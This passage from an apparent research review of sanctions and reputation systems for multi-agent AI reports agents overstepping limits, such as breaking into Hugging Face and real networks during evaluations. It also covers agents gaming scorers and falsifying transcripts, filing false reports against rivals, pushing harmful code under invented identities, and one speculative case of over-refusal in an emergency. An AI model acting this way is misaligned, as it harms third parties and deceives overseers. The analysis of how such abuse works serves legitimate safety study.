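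4. An algorithm looks for the nearest untried combination of fines that should produce this change, using estimates of what each type of driver would pay to break each norm.

The estimates matter because raising a fine changes behaviour only if it takes the fine above the most that someone will pay. Of the four types of driver in the simulation, one will pay up to 2 to break a norm, one will pay up to 1, and two will pay nothing. The table shows the maximum share of drivers who could have a reason to break a norm at each fine, for three mixes of these types.

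| Fine | Even mix | Mostly cautious drivers | Mostly fast drivers who will pay 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the even mix, each increase in the penalty does some good. Among mostly fast drivers, raising it to 1 and then 2 achieves little, and nearly all the benefit comes from raising it to 3. An institution that starts with small penalties and raises them slowly in such a population will collect fines for a long time without changing much.

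A fine of 3 would make every driver obey, but Dell'Anna and colleagues don't aim for full obedience. A norm can be useless or harmful when everyone obeys it, so their strategies sometimes recommend a lower fine, which allows more violations. Such a recommendation may also be a sign that the norm itself is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that changing the fines isn't always enough, but the mechanism in this paper doesn't change the norms.

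Twelve experiments combined three mixes of drivers with four versions of the norms. Each experiment had 256 combinations of fines across two contexts, and each of the six strategies was tested starting from every combination. The strategy that did best overall estimates how far violations of all the norms should change together. It needed about six revisions on average to reach a satisfactory combination.

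The method helped most when few combinations were good enough. In one experiment, only 3 of the 256 combinations were, and the best strategy found one after 12 revisions on average. The other strategies took between 21 and 52, and picking untried combinations at random would take about 63. In the easiest experiments, where a third or more of the combinations were good enough, the method was hardly better than random choice. An institution therefore can't know in advance how much it will gain from the method, because it can't know how rare good combinations are.

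The simulation also assumes that the monitor sees every violation, that the mix of drivers stays the same, and that the estimates of what drivers will pay are accurate. A marketplace could not assume all of this. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that some systems could ask agents to declare their preferences before they enter. But operators would have a reason to understate what they would pay, since a courier firm that expects its answer to set the fine will say that even a small fine would stop it.

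Each revision takes time as well. If the data service needed a week of observation for each one, six revisions would take six weeks, and operators would have to adjust to a fine that changed every week.

The method ignores both repetition and culpability. The fine for a tenth breach is the same as for the first, and after fining a car, the simulation didn't fine it again for the same norm until it had completed a lap. The fine is in effect a price for speeding, and setting it at 2 reserves fast driving for those who can afford it. That may be acceptable if the council cares only about traffic flow. At the data service, small couriers would soon notice that large ones were buying the right to exceed the limit.

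### Is a light start better than a strict penalty?

Starting with light penalties spares honest operators but gives up some deterrence. If a breach is again worth 5 to the courier and the service catches one in five, a flat penalty must exceed 25 to deter it, so 26 would be enough. A graded scheme might instead charge nothing for the first caught breach in a year, 5 for the second, 30 for the third and 40 for each one after that.

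| Operator | Flat penalty, total | Ladder, total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, with two accidents, both caught | 52 | 5 |
| Courier with 100 breaches worth 500, of which 20 are caught | 520 | 715 |
| Courier with 10 breaches worth 50, of which two are caught | 52 | 5 |

The ladder deters the persistent cheat even more strongly than the flat penalty does, and it penalizes the honest operator far less. However, the moderate cheat still makes a profit of 45. That courier has the same record as the honest operator, so a scale based only on repetition has to treat them alike.

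Culpability can separate the moderate cheat from the honest operator. If the service finds false retry labels and starts those cases on the third rung, the cheat pays 30 + 40 = 70 and loses money, while the honest operator still pays 5. A light first sanction makes most sense where accidents are common and the institution can recognise at least some deliberate breaches.

Starting with a mild sanction makes little sense where a single breach can do permanent damage. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players harvest a shared resource such as a forest. If everyone harvests a fully stocked forest intensively in one round, nothing remains to grow back and all later harvests are zero, so a warning after that round would be pointless. In such cases the first penalty has to be severe, or the institution has to block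 the act.

Strict retaliation between the agents themselves has a different flaw. Harré compares his counter with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is easy to run because it needs no central record and forgives at once. But if one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it in the round after that, and they alternate defections indefinitely. Each then serves an average of 1.5 years in prison per round instead of 1. With the counter, the same mistake adds one to the first player's count, and the other player has no need to respond.

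Experiments give good evidence for having sanctions but much less for grading them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reviews laboratory work by Ostrom and her colleagues in which people drew on a shared resource. Groups that couldn't communicate achieved 37% efficiency, while groups that could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions achieved 97–100%. These groups differed in both communication and sanctions, and as Ruan and Zhang describe the work, no experiment varied whether penalties started low.

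They also cite findings that people comply more with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. If this holds for operators, the road-data service might gain more from letting them vote on the ladder of sanctions than from adjusting individual sanctions.

Language-model agents seem to need sanctions even more than people do. According to Ruan and Zhang, Dante repeated Ostrom's experiment in 2025 with groups of five agents. The groups reached 100% efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. This fits the evidence that a model's apology predicts little about what it does next. Again, though, nothing in the account suggests that Dante compared mild penalties with strict ones, and groups of five are very small.

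The study by Willis and colleagues suggests that without sanctions, selfish strategies come to dominate in larger groups and everyone does badly. One of their motivating examples is close to the road-data service: many assistants share a rate-limited interface, and each can use it heavily or hold back. They had three models write 9,216 strategies for games of this kind, with instructions to be selfish in some cases and to serve the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup earned more.

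One of their games shows why penalties may need to depend on group size. Each player decides whether to contribute one unit to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In a group of *n*, a player that keeps its unit gains 1 but loses the 2/*n* it would have received back from that unit. The net gain from free-riding is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. A penalty of 0.6 would therefore deter free-riding in the small group but not in the large one, and an institution that grows may have to raise its whole scale of sanctions.

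Players in these games see only how many others cooperated in the last round, not which ones. Sanctions can't be scaled by repetition under that condition, because the institution has to know who did what. The strongest support for scaling by repetition is still Ye and Steinhardt's finding that an agent's record is more informative than single reports, but that finding doesn't show that the first sanction should be light.

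Harré also gives two examples of graduated sanctions from existing institutions. The circuit breakers of stock exchanges fit poorly, because they stop trading when a threshold is passed, whoever caused the price movement, and so contain damage without sanctioning anyone. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, is a better example. Its community can respond to misconduct with pressure at first and can ultimately remove board members. This shows that a body of global importance can run on graded sanctions, but not that strict sanctions would have worked less well.

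### Language models expect harsher reactions than people do

An institution that handles thousands of breaches a day may want a language model to choose the level of sanction as well as detect the breach. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They built a dataset, NormReact, from 450 everyday norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 people in the United States how others would and should react. The options ranged from doing nothing, through gossip, avoidance and confrontation, to informing an authority, and also included praise. The researchers then put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

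People often expected observers to do nothing, particularly observers who didn't know the offender. They chose "do nothing" in 22% of answers about family and close friends, 38% about colleagues and acquaintances, and 60% about strangers. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none, and some overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models switched from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

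The most relevant result for graded sanctions comes from Rai and colleagues, who compared the strength of an observer's anger or other emotion with the probability that the observer would act. In people's answers, the probability rose gradually with the strength of the emotion, but in several models' answers it jumped almost to certainty at moderate strength. A judge that responded this way would in effect impose either no sanction or a nearly maximal one, leaving the intermediate sanctions unused.

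The bias could also affect agents that are subject to the rules. An agent that overestimates the reaction to a breach may refuse to exceed the request limit even to help the passenger with chest pains, although the service would have waived the penalty. An agent that polices its peers may sanction them too readily.

It is unclear how far the result applies to institutions, because the models predicted how individuals react to each other, not how an institution chooses a penalty under written rules. A stranger often does nothing because it isn't their place to intervene, but the data service is entitled to enforce its own limit, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often it should act. Rai and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If so, the human answers were already too harsh, and the models are further from actual behaviour than the comparison suggests.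 The study didn't vary the wording of the prompts, and a model given the full ladder of sanctions and the agent's record might well choose more moderately.

The service can avoid most of the risk by using the model only for what it can establish reasonably well, such as whether a breach occurred and whether the agent's excuse matches the log. A fixed, published table then sets the penalty based on the gravity of the act, the number of earlier breaches and the evidence of intent. Operators can check the table in advance, and a harsh model can't skip a level of penalty.

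## What happens when agents abuse the enforcement system?

The road-data service can penalize only the breaches it finds out about. It counts requests itself, but it will often learn from another agent's report that a courier is inventing road closures. The agents best placed to notice are the courier's competitors. If a report can get a rival suspended on a busy morning, a competitor gains by sending one whether or not it is true.

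Such false reports are a form of bad-mouthing, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) defines as unfair negative assessments aimed at competitors. In the most detailed test with language-model agents, Ye and Steinhardt found that misaligned agents use a reporting system against their rivals even when nobody has trained or told them to.

### Three environments with a report button

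Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents in each simulation good and half bad. Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, and they repeated every setting with eight random seeds.

| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social marketing | Writes a post that advertises its product | A point for each of 64 simulated users who likes its post best |
| Chatbot competition | Answers the same request as one opponent | A win if more of five simulated users prefer its answer |
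| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The fish it catches, until the stock collapses |

The norms came from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. In each round, an agent could report any number of others, once each, with a reason in its own words. Every agent was told in its instructions that reporting violations was its responsibility and that a report might get the target banned.

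The researchers call some of the bad agents "unintentional". These were copies of a Qwen model finetuned on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. The "intentional" agents were prompted to win at all costs. One version of the prompt didn't mention enforcement, another hinted that the enforcement system was a way to get rid of competitors, and the most explicit told the agent to do so by filing false reports.

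These labels describe where an agent's bad behaviour came from, not whether a particular act was deliberate. One "unintentional" agent decided to report another because their products competed and "it's always good to eliminate competition", which is a clear case of direct disobedience in the typology of Slavkovik and colleagues. An "intentional" agent could also make an honest mistake about its own product. The experiments therefore show how well a reporting system copes with bad agents of different origins, but they don't test whether it can tell an accident from a deliberate breach.

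### What the bad agents did with reports

In the social and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones. The simplest rule, which removes every agent that anyone reports, removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. This was less of a problem in the fishery, because the finetuned bad agents there mostly reported real violations. One possible reason is that every fisher could see how much the others had caught, so real violations were easy to find.

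Agents prompted to behave badly did more damage in the fishery. In one setting, they filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt also had a stronger model read 896 transcripts from the social environment, including the agents' written reasoning. Bad agents linked their reports to competition much more often than good agents did. Some sent private messages asking others to report a third agent, and in the fishery some threatened to report a competitor as leverage. The true rate of abuse is probably higher than the transcripts show, because an agent can file a strategic report without writing down why.

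The chatbot results should be read with some caution. The agents rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a reminder to every agent's instructions. In a single sentence, it asked the agent to consider how to improve its leaderboard standing and whether its last opponent had done anything it should report. This wording comes close to suggesting the connection between reporting and standing that the experiment was meant to detect. The social environment had no such reminder, so its results are better evidence that agents discover this abuse on their own.

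The pattern also appeared with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the social environment, doubling the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports. The rate of false reports stayed about the same whether 16, 32 or 64 agents were competing. Either a false report is worth filing however many rivals there are, or these models don't adjust their strategy to the number of rivals.

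### Five rules for handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules. All of them rely on voluntary reports, and all of them remove an agent for good.

| Rule | What happens to the reported agent | What a false report costs the reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | The system removes it at once | Nothing |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report, and the system removes the agent if the model finds a clear violation | Nothing |
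| Backfire | As in Checked | The system removes the reporter |
| RepVote | The check takes place only when reports from sufficiently reliable agents have built up | Some reputation |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | More reputation with each further false report |

The researchers chose a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the checker because a platform could afford to run it often. The checker reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the target's visible actions over the last three rounds. It answers 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 0 for no violation, and only a 1 confirms the report.

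In the last two rules, each agent has a reputation *ρ* between 0 and 1 that reflects only the reports it has filed. If the checker has confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, its reputation is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty).

Under RepVote, the penalty is *f*, the number of false reports. Under EscRepVote, it is *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*) with *k* = 3, so the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. The constants 2 and 3 give a newcomer a reputation of 2/3.

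When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. Once that score reaches 2/3, the system runs a check, resets the score to zero and updates the reputations of all the reporters. A newcomer's reputation is high enough to trigger a check alone, but an agent with a reputation of 1/3 can't do so with a single report.

### Why mixing true and false reports pays under RepVote

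The table shows what happens to a newcomer that files only false reports, and how many confirmed reports it would then need to return to 2/3.

| False reports | Reputation under RepVote | True reports needed | Reputation under EscRepVote | True reports needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

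Under RepVote, two true reports always make up for a false one. A courier's agent that files 20 true reports and 10 false ones has a reputation of (2 + 20) / (3 + 20 + 10) = 2/3, the same as when it started. It could go on like this indefinitely, reporting real violations by agents it doesn't care about and inventing violations by its rivals. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering.

Under EscRepVote, the same record gives 22 / (3 + 20 + 165), or about 0.12. Each false report carries a larger penalty than the one before, while every true report earns the same credit, so no fixed ratio of true to false reports keeps the agent's reputation up.

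Counting every false report three times would help less than escalating the penalty. An agent that lied in half its reports would level off at a reputation of 0.25, but one that lied in fewer than one in seven could stay above 2/3 indefinitely. Out of 300 reports, a careful agent could make 100 false ones without falling below 2/3 under RepVote, 42 under the fixed triple penalty, and 9 under EscRepVote.

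### How the rules performed

The researchers tested each rule in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of bad agent (the finetuned agents and those given each of the three prompts). They scored each rule by how quickly it removed agents that had broken a norm compared with agents that hadn't. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than random removal. A rule that always removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents scores 2.

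| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first or second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable rule. It came third in the remaining setting, 0.01 behind RepVote. It used less checking than Checked in eight settings, but 71% more in one.

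Backfire was best in five of the six settings where the prompt hinted at or ordered abuse. In the chatbot competition with explicit instructions to abuse reports, it scored 6.83 and EscRepVote scored 1.83. An agent that lies in every round soon gets itself removed under Backfire, whereas under EscRepVote another agent has to report it first. But Backfire also had the worst result of any rule in any setting. It scored 0.72 in the chatbot competition with finetuned bad agents, which is worse than removing agents at random. An institution that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

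The exact ranking is less certain. In a separate test of *k*, the researchers reran EscRepVote in the social environment with finetuned agents, using four seeds instead of eight. It scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 in the main test. That difference of 0.64 is larger than EscRepVote's 0.46 lead over RepVote in the same setting. EscRepVote's consistency across 12 settings is better evidence than any single comparison.

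The score also doesn't show how many violators a rule removed. A rule that removed 7% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would score about 7 while leaving 93% of violators in place. In several settings, EscRepVote removed violators more slowly than some other rules did.

### Honest mistakes

Backfire removes a reporter after a single rejected report. Suppose a good agent files one report a round and the checker rejects 5% of its reports, through either the agent's error or its own. The agent's chance of surviving 15 rounds is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Backfire also treats an uncertain answer from the checker as a rejection, so an agent that reports a borderline case risks the same removal as one that invents a violation.

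Under Backfire, a good agent is safest if it never reports anything. If operators noticed this, they would tell their agents to keep quiet, and violations would go unreported.

EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses some influence but keeps its access. This is its main advantage over Backfire when good agents sometimes make mistakes. Over a longer period, though, it would also harm honest reporters, because its penalty never fades. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would fall below 2/3 at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports. One that is wrong 10% of the time would fall below 2/3 after about 30. The simulations were probably too short to show much of this effect.

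Recovery may also be harder than it looks from the formula. An agent whose reputation has fallen below 2/3 can't trigger a check with one report, and a true report doesn't raise its reputation unless it is checked. So its reputation can't change until there are further reports about the same target.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of Cairn, a system in which agents rate the tools and other agents they use. When agents chose partners at random, the ratings identified almost all the unreliable ones. When agents dealt only with partners that already had good scores, detection collapsed, because the excluded agents no longer produced any evidence. The road-data service could avoid this by checking a small random sample of reports from agents with low reputations, which would give repaired agents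 a chance to regain trust.

Another remedy is to tolerate the errors that honest agents can be expected to make. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this on a simulated marketplace where language-model merchants invented product features and the platform saw only customers' complaints. Some complaints were mistaken, so honest sellers received a few as well. The researchers' rule penalised only the complaints above that normal level:

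penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

*D* is the complaint rate, *τ* the tolerated level, *c* the basic severity and *r* the seller's reputation. *λ* makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and complain less often. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a classical reputation score that, like RepVote, counts good and bad outcomes, and 91% under a strict flat penalty.

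The data service could similarly ignore mistakes in up to 5% of a reporter's reports and escalate only above that. Cheats could still submit false reports within the allowance, but it would limit how much they lied. Yang and colleagues instructed merchants to exploit the tolerance, but the merchants mostly failed because they invented so many features that their reputations fell anyway.

### Graded reputation, but all-or-nothing removal

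EscRepVote lowers a reporter's reputation in steps, but it permanently removes any agent with a confirmed report against it, whether the agent made one deceptive claim in an advertisement or committed fraud repeatedly. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions depend on institutional functions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Removal in these simulations is neither proportional nor reversible, so an honest agent removed because of a false positive cannot return.

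Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future work consider slower access or temporary suspension. The road-data service could apply its sanction ladder to each confirmed report instead of treating it as grounds for removal.

EscRepVote is also very lenient towards liars. An agent that files only false reports loses its influence over enforcement but keeps competing for customers. It may not even have broken a rule in the social environment, where the norms cover only advertisements. An agent with honest posts and dishonest reports would count as compliant there, and removing it under Backfire would count as a mistake. An institution should therefore adopt a norm against filing reports that an agent has reason to believe are false. It could then treat an honest error as an unintentional violation and a planned false report as direct disobedience.

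The simulations also provide little evidence about whether losing reputation deters agents. The agents saw who had been banned, but received no direct feedback about who had reported whom or which reports the checker had examined. EscRepVote could limit the effect of lies, but an agent that lied had almost no chance to learn that lying lowered its reputation.

An agent may not change even when it sees its score fall. In the marketplace of Yang and colleagues, a lower reputation and fewer sales barely affected how often the merchants invented claims. They became more honest only when, after their score dropped, they also received a short note with a request to reconsider what they had done and no mention of honesty. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the rate of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most. A platform can't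 insert such a note into another operator's agent, but it could send one with the notice of a lower score.

### What the simulations leave out

Ye and Steinhardt classify an agent as a violator if a judge found a clear breach in any one round, so a single lapse and constant fraud get the same label. A real marketplace has many agents between these extremes and needs more information about them than whether they are violators.

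Every rule except Naive depends on a checker that can be wrong. If it rejects a true report, the reporter loses reputation or its place. If it accepts a false one, an innocent agent is removed and the liar's reputation rises. The checker also reads the reporter's reason, so a skilled liar might persuade it. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary could attack the checker directly, but they did not test this.

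The proof that laundering fails under EscRepVote assumes a stationary strategy, in which the agent keeps the same mix of true and false reports. A patient agent could instead file 36 true reports, then file three false ones in the week when they would hurt a rival most, and still have a reputation of 2/3 afterwards. The penalty limits how often an agent can do this, but not how much harm each false report does.

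*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that behave well until they have a good reputation and then exploit it. In the study, several agents debate a question, and a weighted vote decides the answer. If three dishonest agents have built up enough weight, they can outvote seven honest ones. To prevent this, the method judges each answer on current evidence as well as on the record of the agent that gave it, and limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, it was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. EscRepVote already has some of this protection, because even a highly trusted agent can trigger only a check, not a removal.

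An agent can also use a good record in one activity to gain undeserved trust in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examined systems that estimate an agent's ability at an unfamiliar task from its results on related ones. An attacker with a perfect record on an easy task and no record on the target task could take over the target task. Ignoring related results for agents with no direct record limited the attack but did not stop it, because an attacker could build a small record on the target task first.

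The same trick works with reports. Suppose a courier's agent files 60 true reports about private users and four false ones about rival couriers. Under EscRepVote its reputation is 62/93, or 2/3, and each report still triggers a check. If the service kept a separate score for reports about competitors, that score would be 2/33, or about 0.06. Ye and Steinhardt likewise suggest that a system could consider whether the reporter and the target compete. Separate scores would also help show whether the false reports were deliberate.

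### When reporters are cheap to create

The simulations used a fixed set of agents. On an open platform, an operator can create many agents to support one another's reports (a Sybil attack) or replace an agent that has a bad record (whitewashing). EscRepVote gives every newcomer a reputation of 2/3, enough to trigger a check. An operator could therefore file one false report per new agent and never incur the escalating penalty.

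*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how serious this could become. It examined ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains. Between its launch in January and 13 May 2026, the system collected more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the records included no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The only reviewers the system blocks are an agent's owner and authorised operators, and they can get around this by opening another account.

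Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers belonged to groups of accounts whose funding could be traced to the same source. This is a warning sign but not proof of abuse, since an honest company may also fund many accounts. The clearer weakness is that influencing a reputation costs so little. The system's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can make or ruin a reputation, and a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent on the cheapest blockchain.

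In Chard and colleagues' simulations of Cairn, agents that gave every peer the worst rating did almost no harm until they approached half the population, when the system suddenly began to condemn nearly all the honest agents. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, EscRepVote did better than chance even with half the agents bad, probably because EscRepVote checks accusations against what the target did, whereas Cairn has to rely on what raters say.

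Institutions can also make manipulation expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating service providers by real payments instead of reviews. When a provider is new to a buyer, its rating depends on how much it has been paid by other customers of the providers that the buyer already uses. A cheating provider can have fake customers pay it for almost nothing, because it keeps the money. But those payments count only if the fake customers also spend money at businesses the buyer already uses, and the cheat loses that money. In tests on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% under a common method that recommends what similar customers bought.

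Payments show how much business someone does rather than how honest they are, and they contain no accusations. The data service could still apply the principle by accepting reports only from operators that are long-standing paying customers, or by requiring a deposit that the operator loses if a report proves deliberately false. A $50 deposit would stop a courier from creating 100 agents to accuse a rival, but it would also discourage a driver with one agent and a true complaint. The service should therefore return the deposit after an honest mistake and let reporters who can't afford one submit evidence that its own staff can check.

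## How have real incidents been sorted and answered?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents doing tasks that their own operators had set interfered with systems whose owners had no part in the exercise. None of these incidents involved an agent accusing a rival.

| Incident | What the operator wanted | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in test programs | About 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face |
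| Three organisations, April to July | Anthropic was testing whether its models could find information hidden on a simulated network | The models gained access to real systems |
| GitHub, July | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set a challenge on a simulated network | Agents targeted real people and tried to plant harmful code in a public software project |
| Medicare, June | OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending | The agent read non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |

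The agents broke both the rules of the exercise and those of the system's owner, and their operators had often told them little about either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluation prompt set no limits on where a model could look. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In its July tests, OpenAI had relied on regimentation, using a network designed to keep the agents off the internet, and once they got past it, they had little except their own judgement to restrain them.

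### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. An agent passes a task by submitting a secret code, called the flag, which it is supposed to get by exploiting a particular weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in early July. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and most of the attackers came from this group.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. According to the report, the agents were trying to find the solutions online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that grades each attempt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation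 that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task. They avoided using it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. This belief was false, so they could have received full marks without involving Hugging Face at all.

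An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions as the main motive for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

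The distinction still matters for prevention. Removing the answers from the internet would stop an agent that is looking for answers, but not one that is trying to fool the grader. By the counterfactual test of intent, a sentence explaining how the scoring worked would probably have removed the main reason for the break-in, but it would also have told the agents that they could cheat without breaking in.

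There is less doubt that the agents knew they were breaking a rule. In the 10 to 30 transcripts examined for this question, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and Wijk and colleagues found none that mistook the break-in for part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and then carried on. The impossible task and the peers' participation are poor excuses, because the agent could have given up.

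A few agents held back. One declined to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. When an agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. So the agents could recognise a norm and act on it, but they rarely did. None alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

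At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, nearly always to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings may concern different logs, but investigators who use transcripts as evidence of intent need to know which ones an agent can alter.

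### One misconfiguration and three reactions

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems that it took, at least initially, for part of the exercise.

Four of the six runs involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the same real company. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company's system was real and continued anyway. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later says this assumption was the reason in every run where a model recognised a real system and continued, but its description of the incident mentions the assumption for only those two.

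Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, and never reconsidered. On Peels's view of ignorance, this false belief would fully excuse the model. That seems too generous, because the model had considered whether the internet was real and dismissed the possibility on thin evidence. Recklessness or negligence would describe the case better.

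The third model, a newer one for internal research, broke into a company's application while it believed the target was simulated, so the breach was unintentional in the ordinary sense. The model later noticed that the system was unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

All three models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, which was the operators' error. That doesn't explain what each model intended once signs of a real target appeared. A marketplace that classified all three incidents as malfunctions would send a repair notice for each and miss that one model knowingly kept going. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

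### Deception without a settled belief

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and recorded 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so these rates don't show how often the most serious behaviour would recur.

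That agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Hiding a breach is the typical sign of direct disobedience, but it's weaker evidence here because AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, then deceiving him was part of the exercise as the agent understood it. AISI could test this by repeating the challenge in a sealed copy of the site and telling the agent that everyone it meets there is real. If the agent still invented identities, the best innocent explanation, that it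 thought the people were fictional, would no longer hold.

Faulty instructions also contributed. In a number of runs, they led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside those limits, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

### An agent that met a refusal

The Medicare agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

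According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal's blocks were telling the agent no and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". If that is right, the agent had more notice of the rule than Anthropic's models did. But a program can treat a refusal as a prohibition or as a technical fault to work around, and its behaviour may look the same either way. The best evidence would be the agent's reasoning when the portal blocked it, but the public statements by ministers and OpenAI describe only its actions.

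### Smaller cases, where error and choice run together

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes less dramatic failures. Over two weeks, researchers tried to provoke mistakes in agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting the email containing the secret, so it disabled its email setup, but the message remained on the mail provider's server.

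The agent chose this act for a respectable reason. In Singh and Singh's terms, the agent would probably pass the subjective test, because it meant to protect a confidence, but it would fail the practical one, because the act left its owner without a working mailbox and didn't remove the secret. Calling the act a malfunction ignores the agent's choice, and calling it disobedience is also wrong if nobody had told the agent whose wishes came first.

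In another case, two agents kept replying to each other for days and used up computing resources. Each reply was a reasonable answer to the message before it, so the waste could have happened without either agent intending it. A limit on the length of such exchanges would solve the problem without anyone having to decide whether it was an error.

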